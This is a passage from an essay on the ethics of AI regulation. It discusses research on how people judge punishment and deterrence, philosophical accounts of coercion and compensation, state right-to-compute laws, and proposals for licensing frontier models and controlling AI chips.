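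These students understood the theory, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their answers. But the tax question also involves treating people in Utah worse than people in California for the same offense. Schkade and colleagues admitted that students might have accepted a nationwide increase, or a cut in California's penalties.

### What people say they punish for

*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) varied how bad a crime was separately from how much a penalty was needed to deter it. The three experiments, at Princeton, had 336, 329 and 351 students. In the second, some students read about a man who dumped toxic waste for personal profit, and others about a man who embezzled money to help his company's underpaid overseas workers. The crime was either hard to detect and likely to attract publicity, or easy to detect and likely to attract little. The students gave the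 dumper about a year in jail and the embezzler three to four weeks. The students noticed the differences in detection and publicity, but these did not affect the sentences.

The researchers then explained both theories of punishment to 96 of the students and asked them to sentence the offender again under each. When the students sentenced by what the offender deserved, their answers barely changed. When they sentenced to deter, they raised the sentences whether or not the crime was hard to detect, apparently taking deterrence to mean little more than being tougher.

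In the third experiment, students also advised a company on how much to spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave prevention an average of 5.5 and catching him 4.2, so they were willing to have the company spend more than usual on prevention. But they recommended spending more on prevention when the embezzler's motives were worse, and not when the crime was harder to detect.

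All the participants were students at one university, and the crimes were intentional. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) reports two further experiments in which the same researchers varied how likely an offender was to commit another crime. Participants again based their sentences on the seriousness of the offense, regardless of the future danger. These findings bear more directly on how harshly to punish a developer who trains a model without a license than on whether to refuse a developer a license, because a refusal isn't a punishment.

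### Later experiments

Baron and Ritov (2009) later ran nine experiments, one with Israeli judges and the others online, for *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*. When people saw cases separately, they paid almost no attention to the chance of detection, as in Phoenix. When they saw the cases side by side, a substantial minority took it into account. Some people said it was unfair to consider the chance of detection, but more said it was relevant because penalties need to deter. Baron and Ritov concluded that people ignore it partly because they don't think about a penalty's indirect effects, and that not everyone is committed to basing penalties on desert.

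Five experiments in a University of Waterloo thesis, *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, conflict more directly with the Phoenix result. People recommended harsher punishments for property crimes when the offender was less likely to be caught, though the increase was smaller than economists would prescribe. For bodily harm, the chance of being caught made no difference. If this holds up, people can reason about deterrence but sometimes choose not to act on it. The AI disasters that worry regulators most would mainly cause bodily harm, so the older findings may still apply to them.

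No known experiment has had people choose between AI regimes that vary independently in fairness and effectiveness. In the closest one, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries compare regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. None of these differences concerns fairness. A suitable experiment might compare a regime that refuses only developers who have broken safety rules with one that refuses anyone above a compute threshold, and vary how many attacks each would prevent.

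### Whether these judgments are mistakes

Like Kaplow and Shavell, Jonathan Baron and Cass Sunstein regard many such judgments as useful rules of thumb that people apply too widely. On this view, someone who imposes a fine that makes a vaccine company stop selling the safest vaccine is making an error like misjudging the length of a line.

But the rightness of a penalty, unlike the length of a line, has no agreed measure. A retributivist would say that the Phoenix jurors ignored the odds of detection because the odds have nothing to do with what the company deserved. Ignoring deterrence is an error only if deterrence is the purpose of punishment, and no experiment on what people do can establish that. Baron and colleagues similarly conceded that the law might have good reason to contain the principle of cleaning up one's own waste, though they called the preference for it a bias because it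 departs from a consequentialist standard.

The experiments are more troubling for people who say they punish to deter. Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) found that people in two nationally representative samples supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws. Such people are inconsistent by their own standards, whatever the purpose of punishment is. A consequentialist will tell them to change the penalties they favor and a retributivist will tell them to change their theory, but the data don't show who is right.

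It also matters whether people keep their view after seeing its drawbacks. Some people began to consider detection when Baron and Ritov showed them two cases together, so they had probably just overlooked it before. The Chicago students saw the argument and still rejected it, so their answers look more like a conviction. They could still be wrong, but a consequentialist would have to argue that they are.

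Most of these experiments also don't show as clearly as they seem to that people apply everyday principles to public rules. The Phoenix jurors and the Princeton students were sentencing particular offenders, which Rawls considers a judge's job, not a legislator's. A person could sentence offenders by what they deserve and still want legislators to design laws for their effects. The Princeton students' support for spending on prevention fits this reading, but the Chicago students' answer to the tax question, which was about a general policy, does not. Baron and Ritov asked about policies in some cases and individual offenders in others, and this had no consistent effect on the answers. None of these experiments asked whether the same act is permissible for both a private person and a government, so they don't test Huemer's claim that most people already hold private persons to a stricter standard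 than governments.

Even a consequentialist may have reason to respect these judgments. Robinson (2007), in *How Psychology is Changing the Punishment Theory Debate*, suggested that punishing people as they deserve might control crime better than trying to deter it. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, explain that this theory, which Robinson calls "empirical desert", is based on the idea that people are more likely to obey a legal system they find morally credible. A law that matches their views about desert may therefore prevent at least as much crime as one designed only to deter. If so, the jurors' rule of thumb works better as a policy than it appears to in a single case. But this argument depends on how much people's obedience varies with their opinion of the law.

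### What the public is likely to accept

The findings are better evidence of which rules people will resent than of which rules are right. Suppose inspectors catch only one in ten secret training runs, so a regulator sets the fine at ten times the expected harm. Many people would probably think this unfair to the one developer who was caught. They might accept a high fine more readily if the developer had worked to hide the run, because secrecy can make an offense seem worse. Schkade and colleagues suspected that secrecy has this effect but did not test it.

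People might also resist rules that make one company pay for another's damage. In the waste survey, 57% of those who answered said it was unacceptable for a large company to pay a bankrupt partner's share, even if there was no other option. They might object in the same way to an AI law that charged surviving developers for a disaster caused by a bankrupt one, but might not object if the law shared the cost with the government.

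Resentment could weaken compliance too. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments in which people saw a punisher as less legitimate, and became less willing to obey the law, when they agreed with the acts it punished. An agency that fined engineers for training a model they all knew to be harmless might therefore lose some of the cooperation it needs to find dangerous models. It is unknown how much cooperation it would lose among AI engineers.

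Schkade and colleagues listed several options for a government that wanted to deter optimally despite public opposition. It could try to persuade people, present the policy in terms they find more natural, move decisions from juries to officials, or keep the policy quiet. A welfarist might be tempted by secrecy if it did no other harm. Rawls and Ripstein would both object to a licensing body hiding the basis of its penalties from the developers who have to pay them, however well the penalties worked.

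## Whether licenses and chip controls are wrongful coercion

Developers who know which conduct a penalty punishes can avoid it, but a published penalty is still a threat. People often make innocent threats, as when a worker says she will quit unless she gets a raise, or a landlord says he will sue unless the tenant pays. So the threat alone is not enough to condemn AI licensing, though many of its opponents think it is. To decide whether a license wrongs a developer, we need to know which threats are coercive and when coercion is wrong.

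### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophers start from the account of coercion in Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Roughly, a man coerces a developer into not training a model if he threatens her with some harm for training it, intends the threat to stop her, and she refrains at least partly to avoid the harm. If she trains the model anyway, he has only tried to coerce her. Nor has he coerced her if she never wanted to train it, because his threat changed nothing. By this account a licensing law coerces few people, since hardly anyone wants to train a model large enough to need a license.

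A threat would make someone worse off than she would be in the normal course of events, while an offer would make her better off. The normal course is hard to define. Nozick imagined an addict whose regular dealer one day refuses to sell him drugs unless he beats somebody up. This is a threat, because the addict could expect to buy the drugs as usual, but the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. Nozick also imagined a master who beats his slave every day and then says he will skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the master is making a threat.

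Suppose the agency tells the developer that she may train her model if she first secures her data center against theft. American developers can now train models without permission, so under a new licensing law this condition would be a threat, because it would leave her worse off than she expected to be. After twenty years of licensing, a newcomer would expect to need permission, and conditional approval would look like an offer. But it would be odd if the coercion ended just because people got used to it. To tell whether the agency is threatening her, we have to decide what she was entitled to do without its permission.

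In *Coercion* (1987), the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew on court cases about contracts, confessions and plea bargains. He concluded that a person is coerced only if she has no acceptable alternative to giving in and the other party threatens something he has no right to do. A gunman who demands a wallet meets both conditions. A prosecutor who offers a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea may also leave the defendant with no acceptable alternative. But if the evidence supports the heavier charge, the prosecutor has a right to bring it, so he does not coerce her.

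A developer who is refused a license has little choice but to comply, because she faces heavy fines and possibly jail if she trains the model anyway. The refusal therefore easily meets Wertheimer's condition about alternatives, so whether it is coercive in his sense depends on whether the state has a right to punish her for training the model without permission.

A duty to register chips burdens her much less, though the threat behind it may still be serious, as with the FRONTIER Act's daily fines for failing to file a disclosure statement. A stranger who demanded her address under a similar threat would be coercing her, even if the form were short. But because registration is such a small burden and leaves her free to train, the state needs a much weaker reason to require it than to refuse her a license.

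A remote shutdown power might not involve a threat. An official who sends a signal to stop a data center owner's chips makes her decision irrelevant rather than trying to influence it, like someone who takes a knife out of an attacker's hand. This is force without coercion in Nozick's sense, and it also needs a justification. The power matters even when nobody uses it, because an official who can stop her data center can threaten to do so unless she hires his nephew. Ripstein's slave with a kind master is unfree for a similar reason. Officials have less to threaten her with if the shutdown power works only under conditions that are fixed in law and that a court can check.

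On Wertheimer's theory, the agency coerces the developer only if it violates her rights. People who oppose licensing because it is coercive must therefore first show that she has a right to train the model, and once they have shown this, the word "coercion" adds nothing to their argument. G. A. Cohen objected to defining force by rights in this way, because it implies that a justly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in prison. It is clearer to call the license coercive whether or not it is justified, and then ask what justifies it, as Huemer does. But in this wider sense, almost every law is coercive, including the laws that protect property.

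### Property and the permission of owners

Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, argued in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923) that a government coerces people when it protects property. He was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government that mostly protected property left people free of coercion. Hale argued that a hungry man may not legally eat food that belongs to someone else. If he has no money, he has to get some from a person who does, usually by working for them on terms they accept. The law doesn't order him to work in any particular factory, but its threat to punish him for taking food gives the factory's owner power over him. Workers also put pressure on owners by threatening to withhold their labor. The pressure hardly matters for small things, such as a particular bag of peanuts, because anyone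 can do without them.

AI developers depend on chips, much as most people depend on a job. In the earlier example of Acme, which ended up with 89% of all AI chips, a newcomer who needs 2,000 chips has to get Acme's permission. In return, Acme could demand half her profits or a promise not to build a rival product. If she enters its data center and uses the machines without permission, the police will remove her and a court may punish her. Even without a licensing law, she needs permission to train her model, and the state enforces that requirement.

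A libertarian can reply that Acme only refuses to share its own property, whereas the agency punishes her for using hers. This difference in rights is important, but both the company and the agency rely on threats of force. She can also go to another owner if there are several, while there is only one licensing agency. Hale's argument is therefore weaker when the chip market is competitive than when a few companies dominate it.

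None of this justifies licensing. Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he thought people deny the coercion in many innocent acts because the word sounds like an accusation. His argument rules out only the objection that licensing brings coercion where there would otherwise be none. Without licensing, owners decide who may train a model, and they do not have to publish their criteria or hear appeals.

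### The right to compute

Several American states have considered laws that would make the government justify each restriction on computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first to pass. Under it, state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own computing resources or use them for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest is compelling if it is of the highest order in protecting the public and the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. Examples include addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, but other interests can qualify.

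Computing resources include hardware, software and algorithms, and the act applies to permits and tests as well as outright bans. These conditions resemble Huemer's for the lifeboat, where force must be necessary and no greater than the emergency requires. If Montana set up its own licensing agency, it could surely argue that preventing a biological attack is an interest of the highest order. It would have more trouble defending a rule that stopped every training run above 10^26 operations, because the rule would also stop harmless models. An order against one model that had failed a test would be easier to defend. A duty to register chips might not count as a restriction at all if the owner could still use them as before.

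The protection has large gaps. The act leaves federal law alone, so it could not stop a federal AI license. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can amend or repeal. And it protects "lawful purposes", so a state that banned unlicensed training might argue that such training is no longer lawful. A court could well reject this argument, since it would make the act almost useless. Hale would also have noticed that the act covers limits on what the owner of a computing resource, or someone the owner has invited, can do with it, but does nothing for a developer whom every owner turns away.

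Similar bills have made slow progress elsewhere. New Hampshire's House passed one in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The House rejected a separate proposal to put the right into the state constitution, where an ordinary law could not have overridden it. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but exempts the General Assembly. A committee approved the bill, but the full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. Legislators in South Carolina and Virginia have also introduced bills, and all of them seem to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026).

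Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute and support these laws, argue that the government should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They describe a family that needs special approval to run its home server because the server is too powerful, and a startup that cannot release software until it completes a vague licensing process, though neither has defrauded or injured anyone. They also object to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models by scale, because even a threshold meant only for the largest developers would make it easier to set a lower one later.

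The worry about lower thresholds is reasonable, but it is a stronger objection to badly limited licenses than to licensing in general. The distinction between conduct and capacity is also less sharp than it looks, because building a large model is itself conduct. The dispute is about whether building one creates enough risk to other people to justify a rule. People need a license to drive, for example, even though most drivers never hurt anyone.

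Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that opposes state limits on local lawmaking, told Route Fifty that one person's right ends where another's begins, as with smoking indoors. She also said that the right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate. These two limits are easy to confuse. The first would justify a rule against training a model that endangers strangers. The second would justify far more, because governments have legitimate reasons to regulate many things, and a right that gave way to all of them would give the developer almost no protection.

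### The constitutional tests

Federal courts already apply tests of this kind to speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how those tests would affect federal licensing of models. Both work at organizations concerned with AI risk, and they wrote for lawmakers who want restrictions that courts will uphold.

Whether a government restriction on AI development is wrongful coercion depends largely on which part of that development it restricts. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government license before sharing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine, but its ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the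 algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that nobody can read as a message. The amendment does not cover hardware.

A duty to register chips, or a device that stops them remotely, would be harder to challenge on free-speech grounds than a ban on publishing research. Montana's act protects chips as well as algorithms, so it doesn't make this distinction.

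Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Mark and Scher think that if the government classified AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint. Courts would then presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. But even if releasing a model counted as speech, courts would probably treat a license to release it as an administrative prior restraint and allow it if the procedure was good enough.

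The Supreme Court described such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The censor must either approve the film within a short, fixed time or go to court and bear the burden of proof, and the court must decide quickly. If courts treated models like films, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would fit this standard badly, because developers usually can't go to court until an order is final. But constitutional claims are an exception, so a developer who thought an order violated her freedom of speech could sue at once.

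The law has a baseline problem too. The constitutional guarantee of due process protects people from losing something they are entitled to without a fair procedure, and it usually protects someone whose license the government revokes more than it protects an applicant. Mark and Scher think the guarantee poses little danger to a licensing regime, but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A legislature can therefore determine, through the wording of the statute, whether refusing a license legally takes anything away from a developer. But the wording doesn't settle whether the refusal takes something away from her morally, just as Nozick's master could not make the daily beating a morally acceptable baseline by writing it into the rules of his house.

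### Predictable force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants much stricter controls than any bill in Congress contains. He proposes keeping the specialized chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centers. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yudkowsky explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) why he supports backing such controls with force but condemns attacks like that one. He grants that a treaty on AI rests on force, and that if diplomacy failed, its members might have to destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons.

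Yudkowsky thinks lawful force differs from other force because people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run state, it comes from a short list of sources, such as the country and the city, whose rules even someone who isn't very bright can learn. Someone who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her over them, but an arsonist gives her no such assurance. He thinks ordinary people are right to feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for violence in the streets.

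This partly explains what is wrong with the man's threat against our developer. Even if she does what he wants today, she cannot tell what he will want tomorrow or how many others like him will turn up. But Yudkowsky admits that predictable force can be terribly unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. People can also predict and easily avoid trouble from a protection racket with fixed prices, or from a statute that openly reserves AI licenses for companies in certain states. Predictability makes a threat less bad for the people who live under it, but it does not show that anyone has the right to make the threat.

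One reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that the difference between them is whether a state does the punishing. The reader's example was the English Parliament, which used force against King Charles I to defend norms that the king was breaking. States can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The June order against Fable 5 supports this objection, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could have predicted from export-control law that it would have to withdraw a model from the public.

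Yudkowsky restricted his claim to states that work well, so he doesn't have to defend the June order. He could also answer that the number of enforcers matters. If fifty private groups each published clear rules about AI, a developer would struggle to keep track of them, and some rules would conflict. This is a good reason to prefer one enforcer, and it doesn't assume that states have special moral rights. But it is much weaker when that one enforcer causes the uncertainty.

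Yudkowsky also argues, separately, that private violence wouldn't work. If an attack ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had planned to use, and if one researcher disappeared, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. In his view, only a rule that applied everywhere could stop the technology. He presents this ineffectiveness as enough reason to reject private violence even for someone with no moral scruples, but it doesn't establish whether the universal rule would be just.

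Avoidability is also harder to guarantee in a treaty than in a domestic law. Our developer could avoid a fine by not training the model. But if a government built a secret data center and ignored every warning, an airstrike could kill cleaners and guards there who had no part in the decision. Only the government could have predicted and avoided the strike, so a defender of the treaty would have to justify the workers' deaths in some other way, presumably by the much larger number of lives at stake.

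Yudkowsky's standard of predictability also conflicts with Montana's standard of narrow tailoring. A rule is most predictable when it draws a sharp line, such as a limit on training compute, and Yudkowsky wants the line drawn conservatively because nobody knows where the danger begins. A narrowly tailored rule would assess each model and spare the harmless ones, but that requires officials to use judgment, which developers can predict less easily than a fixed limit. Letting developers who exceed the limit ask for an exemption on published grounds can reduce the conflict but cannot remove it.

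### Comparisons with other industries

The most common complaint about chip controls is that enforcing them would require mass surveillance. The writer Scott Alexander responded to it in July 2026 while defending Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Eventually, either country could remotely halt the chips at any time.

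Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares most of these chip rules to how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug manufacturers and pharmacies also register and undergo inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale of these medicines in a database that doctors can consult. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with the drug hardly notice the rules. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies.

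Alexander also lists existing rules. In January 2026, as part of its plan to sell some chips to China, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of their customers, make sure those customers check their own, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. Banks check their customers in the same way. He complains that people who call Plan A a dystopia said nothing about these rules.

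The comparison is a good answer to people who accept the drug rules but reject the chip rules as unprecedented. It does not show that either set of rules is justified, and a consistent libertarian will object to both. It also works much better for registration than for remote shutdown. No official, let alone a foreign one, can stop a Xanax factory by sending it a signal. Alexander mentions the shutdown device when he describes the plan, but his medicine examples include nothing comparable.

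He does not pretend that the rules would be free of cost. He thinks the plan would really take away these freedoms:

- Companies in the chip industry would face stricter regulation than about 95% of American industries, up from about 50%. This is a rough guess, and his own first estimate put the industry at only the 75th percentile after the change.
- Buyers of phones and laptops might have to pay a temporary tax if production grew to about twice its present level, until manufacturers could redesign the chips so that nobody could train large models on them.
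- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

The second item bears on Barkley and Chinault's family with the home server, whose fear is exaggerated but not baseless. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, so there is no reason to license a household's machine today. At present growth rates, production would not reach the level Plan A considers worrying until the mid-2030s. Even then, Alexander expects a tax or a design change instead of a license.

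The ban on open-weight models would cause the largest loss. A company that wanted to give its model away would face a threat of punishment. People who would have downloaded the model would lose something useful, but the company never owed it to them, so by Nozick's account nobody would be coercing them. Plan A tries to make up for the loss by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build similar ones. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement, which would concentrate power.

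He also suggests that Americans will probably end up with most of these restrictions anyway, for worse reasons. If he is right, Plan A would burden them less than it seems to, compared with what they can expect. But the slave could also expect to be beaten, and that did not justify the beating. If officials are likely to restrict a developer soon, voters may have a good reason to choose the best available restriction, but that likelihood does not justify imposing it on her.

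### A classical liberal's exception

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls himself a classical liberal and a conservative. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination, special taxes to protect jobs, and pauses in development. He regards the state as a tragic necessity and is skeptical that AI will wipe out humanity. He still supports rules against catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

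Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad. Defending people from large-scale attacks is one of the main reasons to have a state. Companies have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than the companies are worth. Once models become useful as weapons, national-security agencies will want to control them whether or not anyone else approves.

The reason about incentives is the most useful for deciding whether coercion in advance is necessary. In Ball's example, an attack using Anthropic's model does $5 trillion of damage, while the company is worth $800 billion, so it can lose at most 16% of the damage. Suppose a precaution costing $10 billion would lower the chance of the attack by one percentage point (both numbers are invented). It would save society $50 billion on average but save the company only $8 billion, so a company that cared only about its own losses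 would not pay for it. Threatening larger damages would not help, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

Opponents of licensing often propose a milder form of coercion, in which the government waits until somebody does harm and then makes them pay. Ball's example shows why this can fail for the worst harms, even if every court works perfectly. But it doesn't show that a license is the right alternative, because compulsory insurance or audits might be enough, and executives may fear prison or disgrace even when their company has nothing left to lose.

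Ball's last reason is that he fears security agencies will try to keep the best models for themselves. He considers this the worst outcome, and he thinks libertarians who deny the risks will have no influence when it happens. He would therefore set up private institutions between the government and AI companies to give the state some control but not too much. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors are close to this idea. A private auditor may be harder for a president to use against a critic, but the arrangement still relies on coercion if the law punishes a developer for refusing to hire one. Hale's factory owner was also a private party whose power over the hungry man came from the law.

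On Ball's view, someone who dislikes coercion can support a small amount of it now to prevent a state monopoly later. This is a serious argument for a narrow regime, especially for measures that leave officials little discretion, such as registration and audits. It gives the least support to a general power to refuse licenses or stop chips, because Ball expects the security agencies to want that kind of power.

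## Restricting people who might cause harm but have not

The disasters Ball wants to prevent have not happened, and most of the developers whom licensing would stop would never have caused one. Suppose an agency knows that one of a hundred planned models would help someone kill thousands of people, but it can't tell which. If it refuses all hundred licenses, ninety-nine developers of harmless models lose their projects. Most people think it wrong to make the innocent suffer for what somebody else might do, but they also think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. A man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger on a stranger has done something terrible even if the gun doesn't fire. A developer who is refused a license can object that her model is probably harmless, but everyone else can object that letting her build it would gamble with their lives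 in the same way.

Nozick, who treated rights as side constraints, found such cases hard. In Chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he rejects both a rule that lets people do anything to others if they pay for the damage and a rule that forbids doing anything to others without their consent.

### Why payment afterward is not enough

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. Someone who crosses it owes her full compensation, enough to leave her no worse off than if he had never crossed. A system that let anyone cross these boundaries as long as they paid compensation would have several faults.

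Allowing people to take property as long as they compensate the owner would divide the gains from trade unfairly. Suppose a developer would sell her chips for $2 million or more, and a rival would pay up to $3 million. If they bargained, they would agree on a price in between. If the rival may simply take the chips and compensate her, he pays $2 million and keeps the whole $1 million gain.

Allowing harm as long as the victim is compensated would also frighten people. A man who hears that his neighbor got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbor was lucky. But if someone warned him that they might break his arm next month and pay him $2,000, he would spend the month afraid. Many people whose arms were never broken would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. People don't react this way to every loss. Someone who heard that a stranger might borrow his car next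 month, and pay for the inconvenience, would not worry much.

Money cannot fully compensate people for some injuries. Nozick considers letting people sell, while they are alive, the right to any compensation their estates would receive if someone killed them. They could then enjoy the money, but he admits that those who were killed would still not be fully compensated. Paying compensation after an engineered plague would be inadequate because people fear such a plague, it kills, and no company could afford to compensate the victims.

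### Why a ban on every risk fails too

Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. A driver can't ask every pedestrian for permission, and a mining company can't find out in advance whom an accident will kill. If the law punished everyone who harmed another person without consent, even by accident, nobody could do much without risking punishment, and society would lose mines and trains.

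One compromise is to count a risk as violating someone's rights only if its expected harm, the chance of the harm multiplied by how bad it would be, exceeds a cutoff. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and it would be implausible to set one without considering the benefits of the risky activity. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $1 million, an invented figure, a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone does as much expected harm as stealing a penny. A cutoff that low would probably prohibit a good deal of ordinary driving, and Nozick knew of no principled reason for a higher one.

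Small risks also add up. Suppose fifty developers each create a risk too small to worry anyone, but the total is serious. Stopping all fifty would be stricter than necessary, so somebody has to decide which may continue. Nozick concedes that nobody is entitled to decide this in a world without a state. Ripstein would say this is one reason people need a public authority.

### What the public owes a refused developer

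Nozick argues that people may forbid some dangerous activities in advance, but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. His example is a man who may not drive because he has epilepsy, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell which drivers with epilepsy would be harmless, but, Nozick asks, "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" Other people are safer because he stays off the road, so they should help to pay for his taxis.

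Nozick argues that the public may have a right to stop the man only if it compensates him. This is an alternative to stopping him without compensation or leaving him alone. The man can recover only the disadvantage the restriction causes him, not whatever frightened people would pay. Someone who pays another person not to endanger her is no better off than if that person didn't exist, so demanding more would put him in a position like a blackmailer's.

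Many people who lose by a ban get no compensation under this principle. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. A factory owner who may not use an efficient but dangerous process also gets nothing if he has other profitable ways to run his factory. He is worse off than he would have been, but not disadvantaged compared with people in general. The epileptic who is banned from driving is disadvantaged, because nearly everyone else drives and it is hard to live normally without a car.

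Our developer is more like the factory owner. Suppose the large model would have earned her $5 million, while smaller models that need no license will earn her $300,000. Refusing her a license costs her $4.7 million, and under Nozick's principle she would get none of it back, since someone with $300,000 is hardly disadvantaged. If the law closed her whole trade and she had no other way to make a living, the public would owe her enough to return to a normal position, perhaps the cost of retraining, but not the millions she would have earned.

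The people made safer by a ban would have to compensate those it disadvantages. If the danger is a plague, nearly everyone becomes safer, so taxes are a more suitable source of the money than fees on other developers. People abroad would benefit too, but an American agency cannot bill them. Nozick thought the duty to pay would discourage bad bans, because people would not pay for a ban if the added security was worth less than the losses it imposed on those it disadvantaged.

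Nozick was not entirely comfortable relying on his compensation principle without having worked out its details. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger attempt to show that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights fails at every step. But someone can reject that project and still think that the public owes taxi fares to an epileptic it bars from driving.

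### Dangers that depend on another person's choice

Later in the book Nozick adds a restriction that could matter more to the developer than compensation. He imagines a country whose neighbor has set in motion a device with some chance of conquering it. The country may strike first in self-defense, but not just because its neighbor is growing stronger, even if experts think an eventual attack is just as likely. The device will do its damage without any further choice, whereas the stronger neighbor would still have to decide to attack. Nozick suggests that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong. He notes that this would protect a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems.

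A model that might escape human control resembles the device, so on this principle the state could forbid developers to train it. But our developer's model is dangerous only because a stranger might decide to build a weapon with it. Training it is more like publishing the alarm plans, so under Nozick's principle it seems the state may not stop her.

Nozick thought people had to wait until someone made the wrong decision before restricting them, even though they may by then be too weak to resist it. This is hard to accept when one stranger could kill a million people. Police can often catch a bank robber and recover the money, but they can't undo a plague. Someone who holds a threshold view, on which rights give way when the stakes are high enough, could accept Nozick's principle for burglary and reject it for mass murder.

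Nozick also discusses "preventive restraint", which includes curfews, gun control and locking people up because they are likely to commit crimes. He was unsure whether these are unjust in themselves, since every legal system that bans private punishment also restrains people who might have done no harm. But he insisted that the public compensate the people it restrains. If it detained someone on a prediction, it might have to provide a fenced resort with hotels and recreation. He concluded that this requirement left little or no room for such restraints.

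### Paying people in advance

Ball's example of a company that can't pay for the damage it might cause left open whether compulsory insurance would be enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2023) argues in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* that ordinary insurance can't cover a disaster that kills everyone. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times greater than they can afford, they can pool their money to cover whoever is unlucky. But an insurer would sell a cheap policy against killing everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim. So the company would have to pay, in advance, everyone whose life it put at risk.

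Soares thinks a strict libertarian should agree, because someone who risks other people's lives and property, keeps the profits and can't cover the losses is in effect stealing from them. In the comments on the post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he called this "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". Paying those people for the risk would make it a trade. Airplanes, for example, have a tiny chance of crashing onto the people below, who could accept an equally tiny payment for that risk.

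The price is the probability of the disaster times the value of a life times the number of people exposed. With invented figures of 0.1%, $1 million and 8 billion people, it is

0.001 × $1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = $8 trillion,

or $1,000 for each person. A company worth $800 billion, as in Ball's example, could pay a tenth of that. Even if it gave up everything it had, it could buy permission for a risk of only 0.01%. The law would not have to forbid the model, because no company could afford to train it until it had made the risk much smaller. Nozick makes the same point about acts in general. If nobody can pay the required compensation, then allowing an act on condition of payment amounts to forbidding it.

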